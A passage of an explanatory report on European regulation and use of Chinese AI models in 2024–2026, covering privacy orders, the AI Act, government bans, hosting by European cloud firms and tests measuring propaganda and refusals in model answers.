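Moonshot might not lose its access entirely. The rule requires licences and does not cover every small rental, and Moonshot could use Chinese-made chips, though less efficiently. If Moonshot hopes to see the rule softened, it also has a reason to describe the effects as severe. The sources' estimate is therefore better evidence of Moonshot's fears than of what will happen. Because a large model takes months to develop, the first releases after November will show little of the rule's effect. Congress was considering stricter chip controls in early December.

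A chip shortage could push developers towards either open or closed models. A company without enough chips to serve many foreign customers gains from publishing its weights, because Western hosts then supply the computing power and, under terms like K3's, share the revenue. But a company that can train only one large model a year may want to be the only seller of access to it.

### What a firm keeps if releases stop

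None of these limits applies to a copy of a model that a firm already has. The Chinese draft exempts published technology, the American rule covers chips and not finished models, and K3's licence has no clause that lets Moonshot revoke the permission of a user who follows its terms. The firm can keep running the model and train it further for its own work.

A company that wants to be sure of keeping K3 needs its own copy of the model's weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes, so a company with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about three and a half hours and keep them on an ordinary disk. Running the model is much harder, because the weights don't fit in the chip memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is only about 1.1 terabytes. Most firms would still need a host, and hosts retire old models when demand falls, but a firm with its own copy could then rent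 suitable machines from somebody else. A firm that uses Qwen4-Max has no files to keep and would lose the model when Alibaba closed its service.

Without new releases, the model falls behind, and it has no information about events after its training. How much that matters depends on the work. The furniture shop's assistant receives the current refund policy with every message, so an old model could answer customers acceptably for years. A programming tool becomes outdated faster, because software changes constantly and rivals will have moved to better models. Anysphere and Harvey built their products on Kimi, and their customers compare them with the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic, so both companies could fall behind within a year even if they kept the models they have.

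## What European authorities have restricted

In Europe, the main limits come from privacy law, and most of them apply to the chatbot and API that DeepSeek runs. As of December 2026, no European Union rule stopped a private company from running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines or through a European host. The EU's AI Act regulates the models, but it applies the same rules to Chinese and American developers.

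### Italy's order of January 2025

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed because the GDPR covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people inside it, and Italians who already had accounts could still log in on DeepSeek's website.

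The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) declared DeepSeek's handling of personal data unlawful because the company had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, had appointed no EU representative and had not properly answered the regulator's questions. DeepSeek also kept Italians' data in China, which the regulator treated as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The order required DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately.

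The regulator had ordered a foreign company to stop but had not cut off its website, though news reports called this a block. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the site stayed open and that people who had installed the app could keep using it. The order came with an investigation that the Garante left open, and no final decision is publicly known.

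Italy's competition authority has since dealt with DeepSeek as a company that serves Italians, although another Italian authority had ordered the company to stop processing their data. The competition authority opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its answers could be wrong. According to AGCM (2025), DeepSeek offered to show a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and to translate its terms of use. This would be its first version of the site for a single country. The authority accepted these commitments on 16 December 2025 and gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry them out.

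### Other regulators and the rules for civil servants

The GDPR normally lets a company deal with one lead regulator, in the country of its main European office. DeepSeek has no European office, so every national regulator could act separately. Nelson's *European watchdog warns China’s Deepseek AI on ‘further regulatory action’* (2025) reported that regulators in France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg sent DeepSeek questions, and that the national regulators discussed the company together on 11 February 2025. The Dutch regulator also warned the public, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, found that it appointed an EU representative only in late May 2025. The representative is a point of contact for regulators, and appointing one does not give DeepSeek a lead regulator.

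In early 2025, the Dutch government told civil servants not to use DeepSeek's app on work devices. It applied an existing policy on apps from countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, so it needed no new law and made no finding about DeepSeek's software. Denmark and Norway also restricted DeepSeek, according to a Czech cybersecurity agency list described in Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information*.

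The United Kingdom announced no general ban when these governments acted, and its ministers treated use of the app as a personal choice. British privacy law has rules on data transfers much like the EU's, and Britain has not approved China as a destination for personal data either. The EU's AI Act does not govern a British firm's business at home, but it does apply if the firm sells AI products in the EU. The British institute that tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 evaluates models but does not decide who may use them.

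### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June her office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Her office coordinated the report with regulators in three other German states.

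An Article 16 notice requires a platform to review the content and decide what to do, but not to remove it. Apple and Google both refused to block DeepSeek, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The office planned to use the companies' internal complaints procedure and, if that failed, possibly an out-of-court settlement body. No later outcome is publicly known. The report still describes the app as breaking the GDPR, but it stays in German stores unless Apple, Google or DeepSeek removes it.

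The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks the Berlin commissioner chose the wrong tool. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his view that the notice pressed two American companies to judge a complex privacy dispute that a public authority should decide. He would reserve the Digital Services Act for companies that have no European base and refuse to cooperate, and would use a binding order under Article 9, which the recipient can challenge in court. The refusals partly support him, since the voluntary route produced nothing. But DeepSeek fits his description of an uncooperative company fairly well, so he and the commissioner disagree more about procedure than about whether to act through the platforms.

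### The Czech ban and its exemption

The Czech government adopted the broadest rule for public bodies on 9 July 2025. It ordered ministries and the authorities under them to stop using DeepSeek's products, websites and APIs on any state-owned device within 30 days, according to NÚKIB (2025), the national cybersecurity agency. The next day the agency issued a warning to operators of critical systems, such as electricity companies, which must include the threat in their risk analyses and respond with suitable security measures. It rated the threat as high and advised people in senior political and public positions not to use the products at all. Only state bodies have to stop using the products, so Tom's Hardware overstated the warning when it wrote that the agency was banning DeepSeek in most circumstances.

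Both Czech measures exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* also requires that the "entire source code" be public and open to analysis. South Australia and Victoria set nearly the same condition for their agencies. Like theirs, the Czech wording leaves unclear whether the exemption covers models whose weights are published without training data or copies on a Western host.

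The July measures named only DeepSeek, so Czech officials could still use Alibaba's chatbot. On 3 September, NÚKIB (2025) warned about any product that sends data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or that can be administered remotely from there. Its examples included security cameras, solar inverters and large language models. The warning covers Moonshot's and Alibaba's own services as well as DeepSeek's, but it is not a ban.

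The measures differ in how they treat the same model once it runs on a European server.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Model running on a European server | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order, January 2025 | DeepSeek, for data of people in Italy | Not covered | In force; investigation left open |
| Dutch rule, early 2025 | Civil servants, on work devices | Aimed at the app | No withdrawal announced |
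| Berlin notice, June 2025 | Nobody; Apple and Google had to review it | Not covered | Both refused; no later outcome known |
| Czech government resolution, July 2025 | State bodies | Exempt if local and isolated | In force |
| Czech warnings, July and September 2025 | Critical operators, in their risk analyses | July: exempt if local and isolated. September: not covered if no data goes to China and nobody there administers it | In force; not bans |
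| Italian consumer commitments, December 2025 | DeepSeek | Not covered | Accepted for an unlimited period |

### When data sent to China counts as a transfer

The GDPR allows an organisation to send personal data outside Europe only under certain conditions, but it does not define such a transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, therefore set three tests in its guidelines (EDPB, 2023). A transfer takes place when the sender is subject to the GDPR for that use of the data, the sender passes the data to another organisation, and that organisation is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

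A person who types her own complaint into DeepSeek's app does not meet these tests, because she is not an organisation passing on someone else's data, and DeepSeek collects the data from her directly. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* notes that the guidelines give nearly the same situation as their first example of something that is not a transfer, and that DeepSeek tells users in its policy that it directly collects and stores their data in China. Christakis therefore thinks Berlin accused DeepSeek under the wrong article.

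Berlin's annual report, however, describes DeepSeek passing users' data to Chinese processors, companies that handle data on its behalf. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR and the processors are separate organisations in China, so all three tests may be met at that stage. Even if the transfer rules did not apply, that alone would not make the app lawful. The Italian order did not rely on them, and *DeepSeek One Year Later* found other recurring complaints from regulators, including training on users' data without a clear legal basis and weak protection for children.

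A business that uses the Chinese service has a much clearer problem. Suppose the furniture shop is in Lyon and sends its customers' complaints to DeepSeek's API. Because the shop is subject to the GDPR and gives the data to a company in China, it is the exporter and must legally justify the transfer, in addition to any duties DeepSeek has.

The shop would first look for an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Countries with one, such as Japan and South Korea, can receive the data without further formalities, but China has none.

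Without such a decision, the shop needs what the GDPR calls appropriate safeguards. These are usually standard contract clauses, written by the Commission, in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. But a contract does not bind the Chinese state. Since a 2020 judgment by the EU's highest court, exporters have had to check whether the destination's law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises and, if so, add protection or stop the transfer. For DeepSeek, the shop would have to explain why the National Intelligence Law's duty to cooperate does not undermine the clauses. Kamp's office concluded that DeepSeek had not given it convincing evidence of this, and a shop with thirty employees is unlikely to do better. Encryption would not help much, since the model needs the unencrypted message to answer it.

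Some exceptions remain, such as when a customer has been told of the risk and explicitly consents. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly, as intended for occasional transfers, so they are a poor basis for a support chat that sends every complaint to China. A shop that wrongly relied on one could be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why hosting in Europe mostly avoids these rules

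If the shop uses a French host that runs Qwen in Paris, the customer's complaint goes from Lyon to Paris and stays there. No organisation in China receives it, so the third test is not met and the rules on transfers to China do not apply. Importing the model's weights from China sent none of the shop's data there. The rules also do not apply if the shop hosts the model itself.

The shop still has ordinary privacy duties. It needs a contract with the host, must tell customers how it uses their data and must keep the data secure. It also has to check who can open the data remotely. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European data its staff in China could open had protection equivalent to the EU's. Data stored in a European data centre could therefore still count as transferred to China if engineers in Shanghai can open it.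 With an American host, the shop would have to follow the EU's separate rules for data going to the United States, which are much easier to meet.

Privacy law can also apply to how a model was trained. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that unlawful training can affect the lawfulness of using the model later. It expects firms that adopt a model to reasonably check how the developer trained it, but few Chinese developers publish enough about their training data for a small firm to do so. In principle a regulator could object to a European firm's use of R1 on these grounds, though none of the measures in the table did. The same issue applies to many American models.

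### What the AI Act asks of a Chinese developer

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The rules apply to any developer, wherever it is based, that makes such a model available in the EU, including by publishing the weights on a site that Europeans use. They began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models released before then, such as R1 and Kimi K2, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but newer ones, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, must comply from release.

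A developer must normally write technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A developer from outside the EU must normally also appoint an authorised representative there.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the requirements to provide documentation, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, which is awkward for developers that keep that data private. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model.

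Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses or restricts users above a certain size. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify. Kimi K3's probably does not, because larger companies that sell access to models need an agreement with Moonshot. Qwen4-Max has no public weights, so Alibaba must meet all five duties if it offers the model in Europe.

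The relief also ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model under R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The largest models of 2026 may well exceed it, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. In either case, the developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this last duty makes little sense when the developer has published the weights.

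### European firms that modify a Chinese model

A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could become its legal provider, with a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The Lyon shop would be far below that threshold. If it trained DeepSeek's V3 on 100,000 past chats of 3,500 tokens each, going through them three times, the same formula gives about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations. A third of V3's original training is about 4,700 times as much. Where a firm cannot find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for ordinary models, which the shop would also be far below. A company that retrains a model heavily, as Harvey and Anysphere did with Kimi, has more reason to do the calculation. If it exceeds the threshold,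 its duties cover only its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk.

Tencent's licence excludes the EU. If a developer clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, the guidelines treat a European firm that builds the model into a product as the model's provider. A Berlin company that ignored Tencent's exclusion would therefore breach the licence and also take on a provider's duties, which it could hardly fulfil because it has none of Tencent's training records.

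### Who enforces the AI Act

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

These powers have more force against a company with European offices and customers than against Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Commission would have the same trouble as the Garante in collecting a fine, and a withdrawal order could not recall copies already on European servers. Still, a developer that wants to sell services in Europe would have a reason to cooperate, and a large European host might drop a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Developers can show compliance more easily by signing a voluntary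 code of practice, but no major Chinese developer was among its first signatories in August 2025.

The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which linked the story to Anthropic and OpenAI, not to a Chinese company. The European Commission's AI Office also has limited staff, with more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission (2026) plans an evaluation service to help the office judge models' abilities and risks, including in cybersecurity, but does not expect it to operate before 2027.

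### Would the Cybersecurity Act reach AI models?

The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to Chinese models as to others. But a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026, would let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from them in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, health and public administration. Its most definite requirement would be that mobile networks remove high-risk suppliers' equipment. This would turn the advice on Huawei and ZTE, which many member states had followed only partly, into a binding rule.

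The proposal's general powers are broad enough to cover AI models, but the EU would first have to name China as a country of concern, and then decide that a system in a critical sector, such as the software that balances an electricity grid, was sensitive enough to need protection. It could then keep a Chinese developer's API out of that system fairly easily, because the developer is clearly the supplier. Downloaded weights would be harder to restrict. A grid operator that runs a free copy of Qwen has no contract with Alibaba and receives no service from it, so the operator could argue that Alibaba is not its supplier. A model that a European firm had fine-tuned and renamed would be even harder to restrict.

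The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before any of this can take effect, and some governments want to keep making national security decisions themselves. The Lyon shop is not in a critical sector, so it would not be directly affected. A hospital choosing a model for a system it expects to keep for ten years has more reason to follow the negotiations.

No comparable proposal addresses slanted answers. A report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency warned that developers who quietly build on Qwen may also spread Chinese propaganda, according to its co-author Alex Colville in EU DisinfoLab's *Can European software built on cheap Chinese AI models be trusted?*. None of the measures above would make a developer remove that slant.

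### The tests of Chinese models in 2026

ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) confirmed in October 2026 that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. Politico first reported the tests, and Stanciuc (2026) summarised its report for The Next Web in *EU’s cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models*.

The Joint Research Centre's work is a general comparison that also includes leading American and European models. A Commission spokesperson, Maciej Berestecki, said it examines the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers, so its researchers' prompts do not go to the developers, the same protection the Czech exemption requires. It has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. A second official said safety and security were not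 the study's main focus, so a good result would be weak evidence that a model resists hijacking or writes secure code.

ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models, according to Stanciuc's summary of an interview with its director, Juhan Lepassaar. What the agency is looking for in them is not public. It is probably interested in cybersecurity, since The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that it is also testing those models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. European officials want to study both kinds because, according to a Council of the EU document, models, including open ones, can already strengthen the EU's defences, while the most advanced abilities come mainly from outside the Union.

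No EU rule turns either body's test results for a Chinese model into a licence, certificate or ban, and the Commission said it had no plans to use the models in its daily work. A Czech ministry would still have to avoid DeepSeek's API however well the model scored. The two bodies are also building a joint platform where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks, and they expect to finish it by the end of 2026. The platform could help a hospital learn how a model behaves in a system like its own, which general scores do not show.

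Open weights made the tests easier to start. Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, but ENISA did not get to test the model until September, after months of arranging access. To test a published Chinese model, the agency needed only to download the files and find computers large enough to run them.

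## How European firms get Chinese models, and how that differs from the United States

The furniture shop in Lyon may lawfully run Qwen on a French server, and several French companies rent out servers with the model already installed. European hosts quickly added Chinese models to their catalogues in 2026, often under the label of digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. But few companies say they use these models, at least in Germany, the only country with detailed figures.

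### What German companies say they use

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, commissioned a telephone survey of 603 companies with at least 20 employees between early July and mid-August 2026. Among the companies that use AI, 2 percent used DeepSeek and 1 percent used Alibaba's Qwen, according to Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026). By comparison, 76 percent used ChatGPT, 35 percent Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent Google's Gemini, and all three American products had gained since 2025. No company mentioned Mistral, the French firm that is Europe's leading model developer.

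Such small percentages are based on only a few companies. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) put the share of companies that use AI at 57 percent, which would be about 340 of the 603. Two percent of 340 is about seven companies, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. Bitkom warned against drawing conclusions from small differences between products, so the survey does not show that DeepSeek is more popular in Germany than Qwen.

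It is also unclear what the companies counted. Bitkom asked which AI "applications" on a list they used. A company whose employees use DeepSeek's app would name DeepSeek, and one that rents Qwen from a German host might name Qwen if the manager on the phone knew about it. Some respondents evidently counted models as well as apps, because 8 percent named Meta's Llama, which businesses mostly use as downloadable weights. But a company whose support software contains a fine-tuned Qwen would probably name the software vendor or nobody. The survey therefore misses much of the less visible use, and it doesn't distinguish a company that sends customer records to DeepSeek from one that runs DeepSeek on an isolated machine.

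The zero for Mistral is another reason for caution, because *Europas KI-Problem* (2026) had reported in July that one German company in ten used a European model. The surveys may have defined "European" differently. SAP's AI functions, for example, reached 6 percent in the Bitkom survey. SAP is a German company, but its software can run on other developers' models.

Private users in Germany are more likely than companies to use DeepSeek. Bitkom found in 2026 that 8 percent of people who use AI used it, four times the company figure. Privacy law may explain part of this, because its rules on sending data to China bind companies but not people who use the app for themselves. Many companies also already buy software from Microsoft, which makes Copilot the easy choice.

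In the same summer survey, Bitkom asked companies which countries they would prefer their AI to come from, allowing several answers. Only 12 percent named China, down from 18 percent in 2025, and the share naming the United States fell from 51 to 41 percent, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026). While 96 percent wanted German AI, 64 percent would not accept drawbacks such as a higher price or fewer functions to get it. Many companies therefore want a local supplier that matches foreign models on price and quality. A European host can try to meet this demand by renting out a Chinese open-weight model from a German data centre.

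French and EU-wide surveys measure AI use without separating models by origin. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, 67 percent of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way (Genre and Parpais, *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, 2026). Across the EU, 42 percent of small and mid-sized companies used AI or software that helps managers organise work (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). Customer service was their most common use, so the shop's support chat is typical. There appears to be no comparable British figure. The German result may not hold elsewhere, particularly in France, where hosts have promoted Chinese models heavily.

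### European companies that sell Chinese models

In June 2026 OpenRouter, a marketplace and the source of many of the American usage figures, listed no European supplier of GLM-5.2. AI-Radar counted 16 suppliers of the model there, all operating from the United States, Singapore or China. However, European cloud companies mostly sell directly to their customers, so a search of OpenRouter would miss them.

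By November, European customers could get Chinese models from many companies. In *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), Tristan Mendès France, a French writer on digital culture and disinformation, lists among the providers OVHcloud and Scaleway in France, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom in Germany, and Regolo in Italy, which advertised a "DeepSeek European sovereign API". Cloud Temple, which holds the French cybersecurity agency's label for trusted cloud services, also offered them. In Switzerland, Proton and Infomaniak ran their own assistants partly on Qwen. Infomaniak's *The best open source AI on demand in a sovereign cloud* also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for customers who want to build their own software.

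Mistral's decision to join them was more surprising because it trains competing models. In August 2026 it announced that its platform would support other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It argued that open weights let customers see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build. According to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*, GLM would run on the same infrastructure as Mistral's own models, with the same regional controls and service commitments. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) reported that Chinese models had won over France's "sovereign" suppliers and influenced Mistral's strategy. Mistral presumably expected that some customers would otherwise rent GLM from another provider.

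Mistral's developer page, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), describes the model as served "without Mistral modifications", whereas Microsoft told the US Senate that it had altered R1 before selling it. Mistral's customers therefore get a French contract and a European server, but the model still behaves as Z.ai trained it. Mistral added GLM-5.2 to its documentation on 6 August, then marked it as outdated on 29 September and directed new customers to GLM-5.3. A firm that had spent September testing GLM-5.2 would have had to repeat its tests on the new version.

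European hosts cannot sell every Chinese model on these terms, because some licences exclude the EU or require larger hosts to negotiate. European firms can also rent Chinese models from an American cloud company's European data centres, or run them themselves. Mendès France reported that Revolut, the London-based bank, runs GLM on its own servers to write code for its engineers. The Italian outlet Startmag, drawing on CNBC's reporting, named Siemens alongside Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that had chosen Chinese AI.

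### Chinese models in universities and ministries

European public bodies have adopted Chinese models more openly than American public bodies have. The university computing centre in Göttingen, whose AI service receives money from the German research ministry, offers researchers and students DeepSeek and six Qwen models. Potsdam's university connected DeepSeek to its AI service in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. The universities in Mainz and Heidelberg and the Czech public research network offer Qwen, GLM or Kimi. The Czech network's offering does not conflict with the government's ban, which names only DeepSeek.

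The French government runs Chinese models for its own administration. Its digital directorate, DINUM, operates Albert API, a platform that connects public bodies' software to AI models and serves more than 70 projects and 100,000 requests a week. In October 2026 the platform offered Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and, as an experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Mendès France (2026) in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2*. DINUM planned to remove Qwen3-Coder on 31 October and told users to replace it with DeepSeek. It warned them that DeepSeek might censor some answers and advised them to use it only for code.

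Mendès France put 20 questions in French about politically sensitive subjects to both models, asking each question 20 times. DeepSeek repeated Beijing's line or refused to answer in 86 percent of cases, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 28 percent. DeepSeek also did worse in coding, the one use that DINUM recommended. Across 17 programming tasks that touched on these subjects, it refused or inserted the official line 58 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Qwen3-Coder. He asked DeepSeek 15 times for a web component that would display the Xinjiang detention camps counted by an Australian research institute. It never wrote the component, and in one reply it called the camps legitimate vocational training centres.

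All 17 tasks concerned subjects that Beijing censors, so a ministry building a form for fishing permits would rarely meet this problem, but a foreign ministry building a database of human rights reports would meet it immediately. Mendès France did not test whether the political subjects also made the code less secure, as CrowdStrike had found with R1.

One French ministry has stopped using a Chinese model. In June 2026 about 100 officials at the Treasury, part of the economy ministry, tested HéphAIstos, an assistant that ran on Qwen. The ministry ended the test on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model after senior officials complained of slanted answers about China, according to L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois*. One senior official told Le Monde that the choice of Qwen was extremely serious for the advice the government receives on trade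 policy towards China. Mendès France found it odd that DINUM, another arm of the state, was preparing to adopt DeepSeek four months later. The two decisions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because Treasury staff asked about China as part of their job, while DINUM recommended DeepSeek for programming.

Portugal's state-funded model, Amália, was built on EuroLLM, a European model, rather than on a Chinese one. It received up to €7 million from Portugal's recovery plan. But its developers used DeepSeek to generate some of the examples for its safety training and an Alibaba tool to select among them. This is a form of distillation, and a buyer who asked only which base model Amália uses would not find out about it.

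### What the models answered

For his November article, Mendès France collected 4,409 answers between 23 and 31 October 2026. He used the Mistral and OVHcloud APIs and also queried Amália and EuroLLM. The questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, were in French, English and Chinese, plus Portuguese for Amália.

| Model and supplier | What Mendès France counted | Result |
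|---|---|---|
| GLM, from Mistral | Propaganda or refusal | 64% in Chinese, 47% in English |
| Qwen 3.5, from OVHcloud | Propaganda or refusal | About two thirds overall; 77% in English, 44% in French |
| Mistral Medium, Mistral's own model | Denial that Xinjiang has camps | 69 of 70 answers in Chinese; none of 10 in French and English |
| Amália | "No" on the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and 1989 | 11 of 12 in Chinese, 9 of 12 in Portuguese, 6 of 12 in English |
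| EuroLLM, the base of Amália | The same | 0 of 36 |

The results for Qwen and GLM are the most useful to a European firm. Qwen 3.5 went wrong in English more often than not, so its errors could affect even a company with no Chinese-speaking customers. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, followed the party's line much more often in Chinese than in English. Scaleway and IONOS sell Qwen 3.5, so their customers should expect similar answers unless the host adds a filter.

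These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because Mendès France chose subjects that Beijing censors. If a customer of the furniture shop asked the support chat whether the cotton in a sofa cover might come from forced labour in Xinjiang, a model with this slant could reply, in the shop's name, that there is no forced labour there. Such a question might come up only once in a thousand chats, but a shared screenshot of that reply would embarrass the shop. The percentages also combine refusals with false statements, and a refusal would do the shop much less harm.

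Some of the samples are small or narrow. Amália gave only 36 answers. The 70 Chinese answers from Mistral Medium all concern one subject, so they show a consistent error on that subject, not a general tendency to follow the party line. The counts also depend on Mendès France's own judgement of what is propaganda, although few would dispute that a flat denial of the camps qualifies. He tested models through APIs, and finished products may have further safeguards. Infomaniak told him that it controls its Qwen-based assistant, Euria, with instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia, and Euria correctly answered the few questions he asked it.

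It isn't clear why a French model produces denials of the camps when prompted in Chinese. The cause could be its training data, since much Chinese-language text on the internet follows the official line. Mistral also trains on synthetic data, which other models generate, and some of it could have come from a Chinese model. Outsiders cannot check either explanation because, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral does not disclose the sources of its data. The Treasury officials who moved from Qwen to Mistral probably did not get these denials if they asked their questions in French.

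Amália provides better evidence. Its European base model never gave the false "no", but the fully trained version gave it in 26 of 36 answers, so the fault arose in later training. The DeepSeek-generated safety examples are the obvious possible cause, and CrowdStrike had seen something similar in an American model distilled from R1. But Amália's training also included other material, and nobody has retrained the model without DeepSeek's examples to see whether the denials disappear.

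None of the hosts that Mendès France checked warned customers about slanted answers. Mistral, OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS, Deutsche Telekom and Proton did not reply to him. Infomaniak replied but did not say whether it tells Euria's users that the assistant relies on Qwen. DINUM's one-line warning about DeepSeek was more than most commercial customers got, but DINUM gave no such warning for Qwen3-Coder.

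### The argument over sovereignty

European firms have reason to want models that no American company can switch off. Bitkom (2025) found that 51 percent of German companies considered themselves strongly dependent on the United States for digital technology in November 2025, up from 41 percent in January. Their dependence on China had risen too. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) write in a position paper that tensions between Washington and Beijing increasingly draw companies into conflicts that are not their own.

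In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone until 1 July. Forgenex's *OVHcloud Challenges the US and China with Frontier AI Models* cites the withdrawal as a reason for Europe to have its own alternatives, although it describes a suspension for foreign citizens only. Startmag reports that Per Roman, founder of the venture capital fund Bullhound Capital, told CNBC that the main concern two years earlier had been China, but "today, in Europe, the biggest concern is the United States".

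European sources cite the withdrawal as a reason to hedge, but there is no good evidence of how many firms changed what they bought because of it. Forgenex is a company blog, and Roman was speaking about the United States in general. The fall in German companies' preference for American AI is consistent with an effect, because Bitkom's interviews began in July, days after Anthropic's models came back. But the previous survey was a year earlier, and trade disputes or price rises could have caused the same fall.

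A Chinese open-weight model on a European server protects well against such a cut-off, since the copy keeps working whatever its developer does. EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a report by the experts who advise the German government on research, notes that open models can be adapted without licence fees and that many now come from Chinese companies.

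Mendès France accepts that hosts advertising European data storage do keep the data in Europe. He objects that hosting a model in Paris or Göttingen does not remove the Communist Party's line from it, and he calls each integration a small Trojan horse. He is right that hosting does not remove the line, but he does not distinguish between a school's history tutor and a tool that sorts invoices.

Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* argues that China's policy aims less at building superintelligence first than at spreading its AI as widely as possible, using open weights to do so abroad. It draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that the country that applies a general technology most widely gains the most from it, as the United States did with electricity. If that reading is correct, a European host that promotes Qwen is helping China's government achieve its aim. The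 host's customers may still get a good deal now, but those who rely on Chinese models will need later versions, which could come on worse terms.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told Forgenex: "Sovereignty doesn’t eliminate the kill switch. It changes who holds it." A cutoff of a closed American model can stop a running service, whereas a cutoff of Chinese open weights can only stop the supply of new versions. Most firms would find the second risk much easier to accept, which is the strongest point in favour of the hosts.

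But this argument applies to open weights from any country. An American or French open-weight model on the same server would keep running just as well, without the censorship that Beijing requires. European hosts choose Chinese models because they are strong and cheap, and because companies that want sovereignty mostly refuse to pay extra for it. The hosts also depend largely on Nvidia chips, so Washington would keep considerable influence over European AI even if every firm in Europe ran Qwen.

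### Europe and the United States compared

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Still reachable, despite the Italian order and the Berlin notice; firms that send customers' data to China must justify it under privacy law | Lawful for private users; federal bodies and several states bar DeepSeek from their devices |
| Hosted open-weight models | Lawful; OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS, Mistral and others sell them | Lawful; Microsoft, Amazon, Google and specialist hosts sell them |
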